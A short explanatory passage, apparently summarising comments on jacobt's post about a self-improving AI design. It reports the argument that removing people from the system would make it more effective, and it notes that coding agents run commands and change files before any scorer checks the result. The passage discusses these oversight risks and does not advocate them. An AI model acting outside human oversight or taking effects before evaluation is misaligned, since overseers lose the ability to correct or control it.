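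The commenter thought that removing people from such a system would make it far more effective, so someone would eventually do it. The situation would be stable only while a very careful project was the only one with the technology. In the post, jacobt had already called deliberate misuse the design's biggest danger and recommended developing it in private, with more people and computers than any malicious competitor.

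Most current self-improvement loops already start with agents. A coding agent runs commands and changes files while it works, and those actions can have effects before any scorer evaluates the result.
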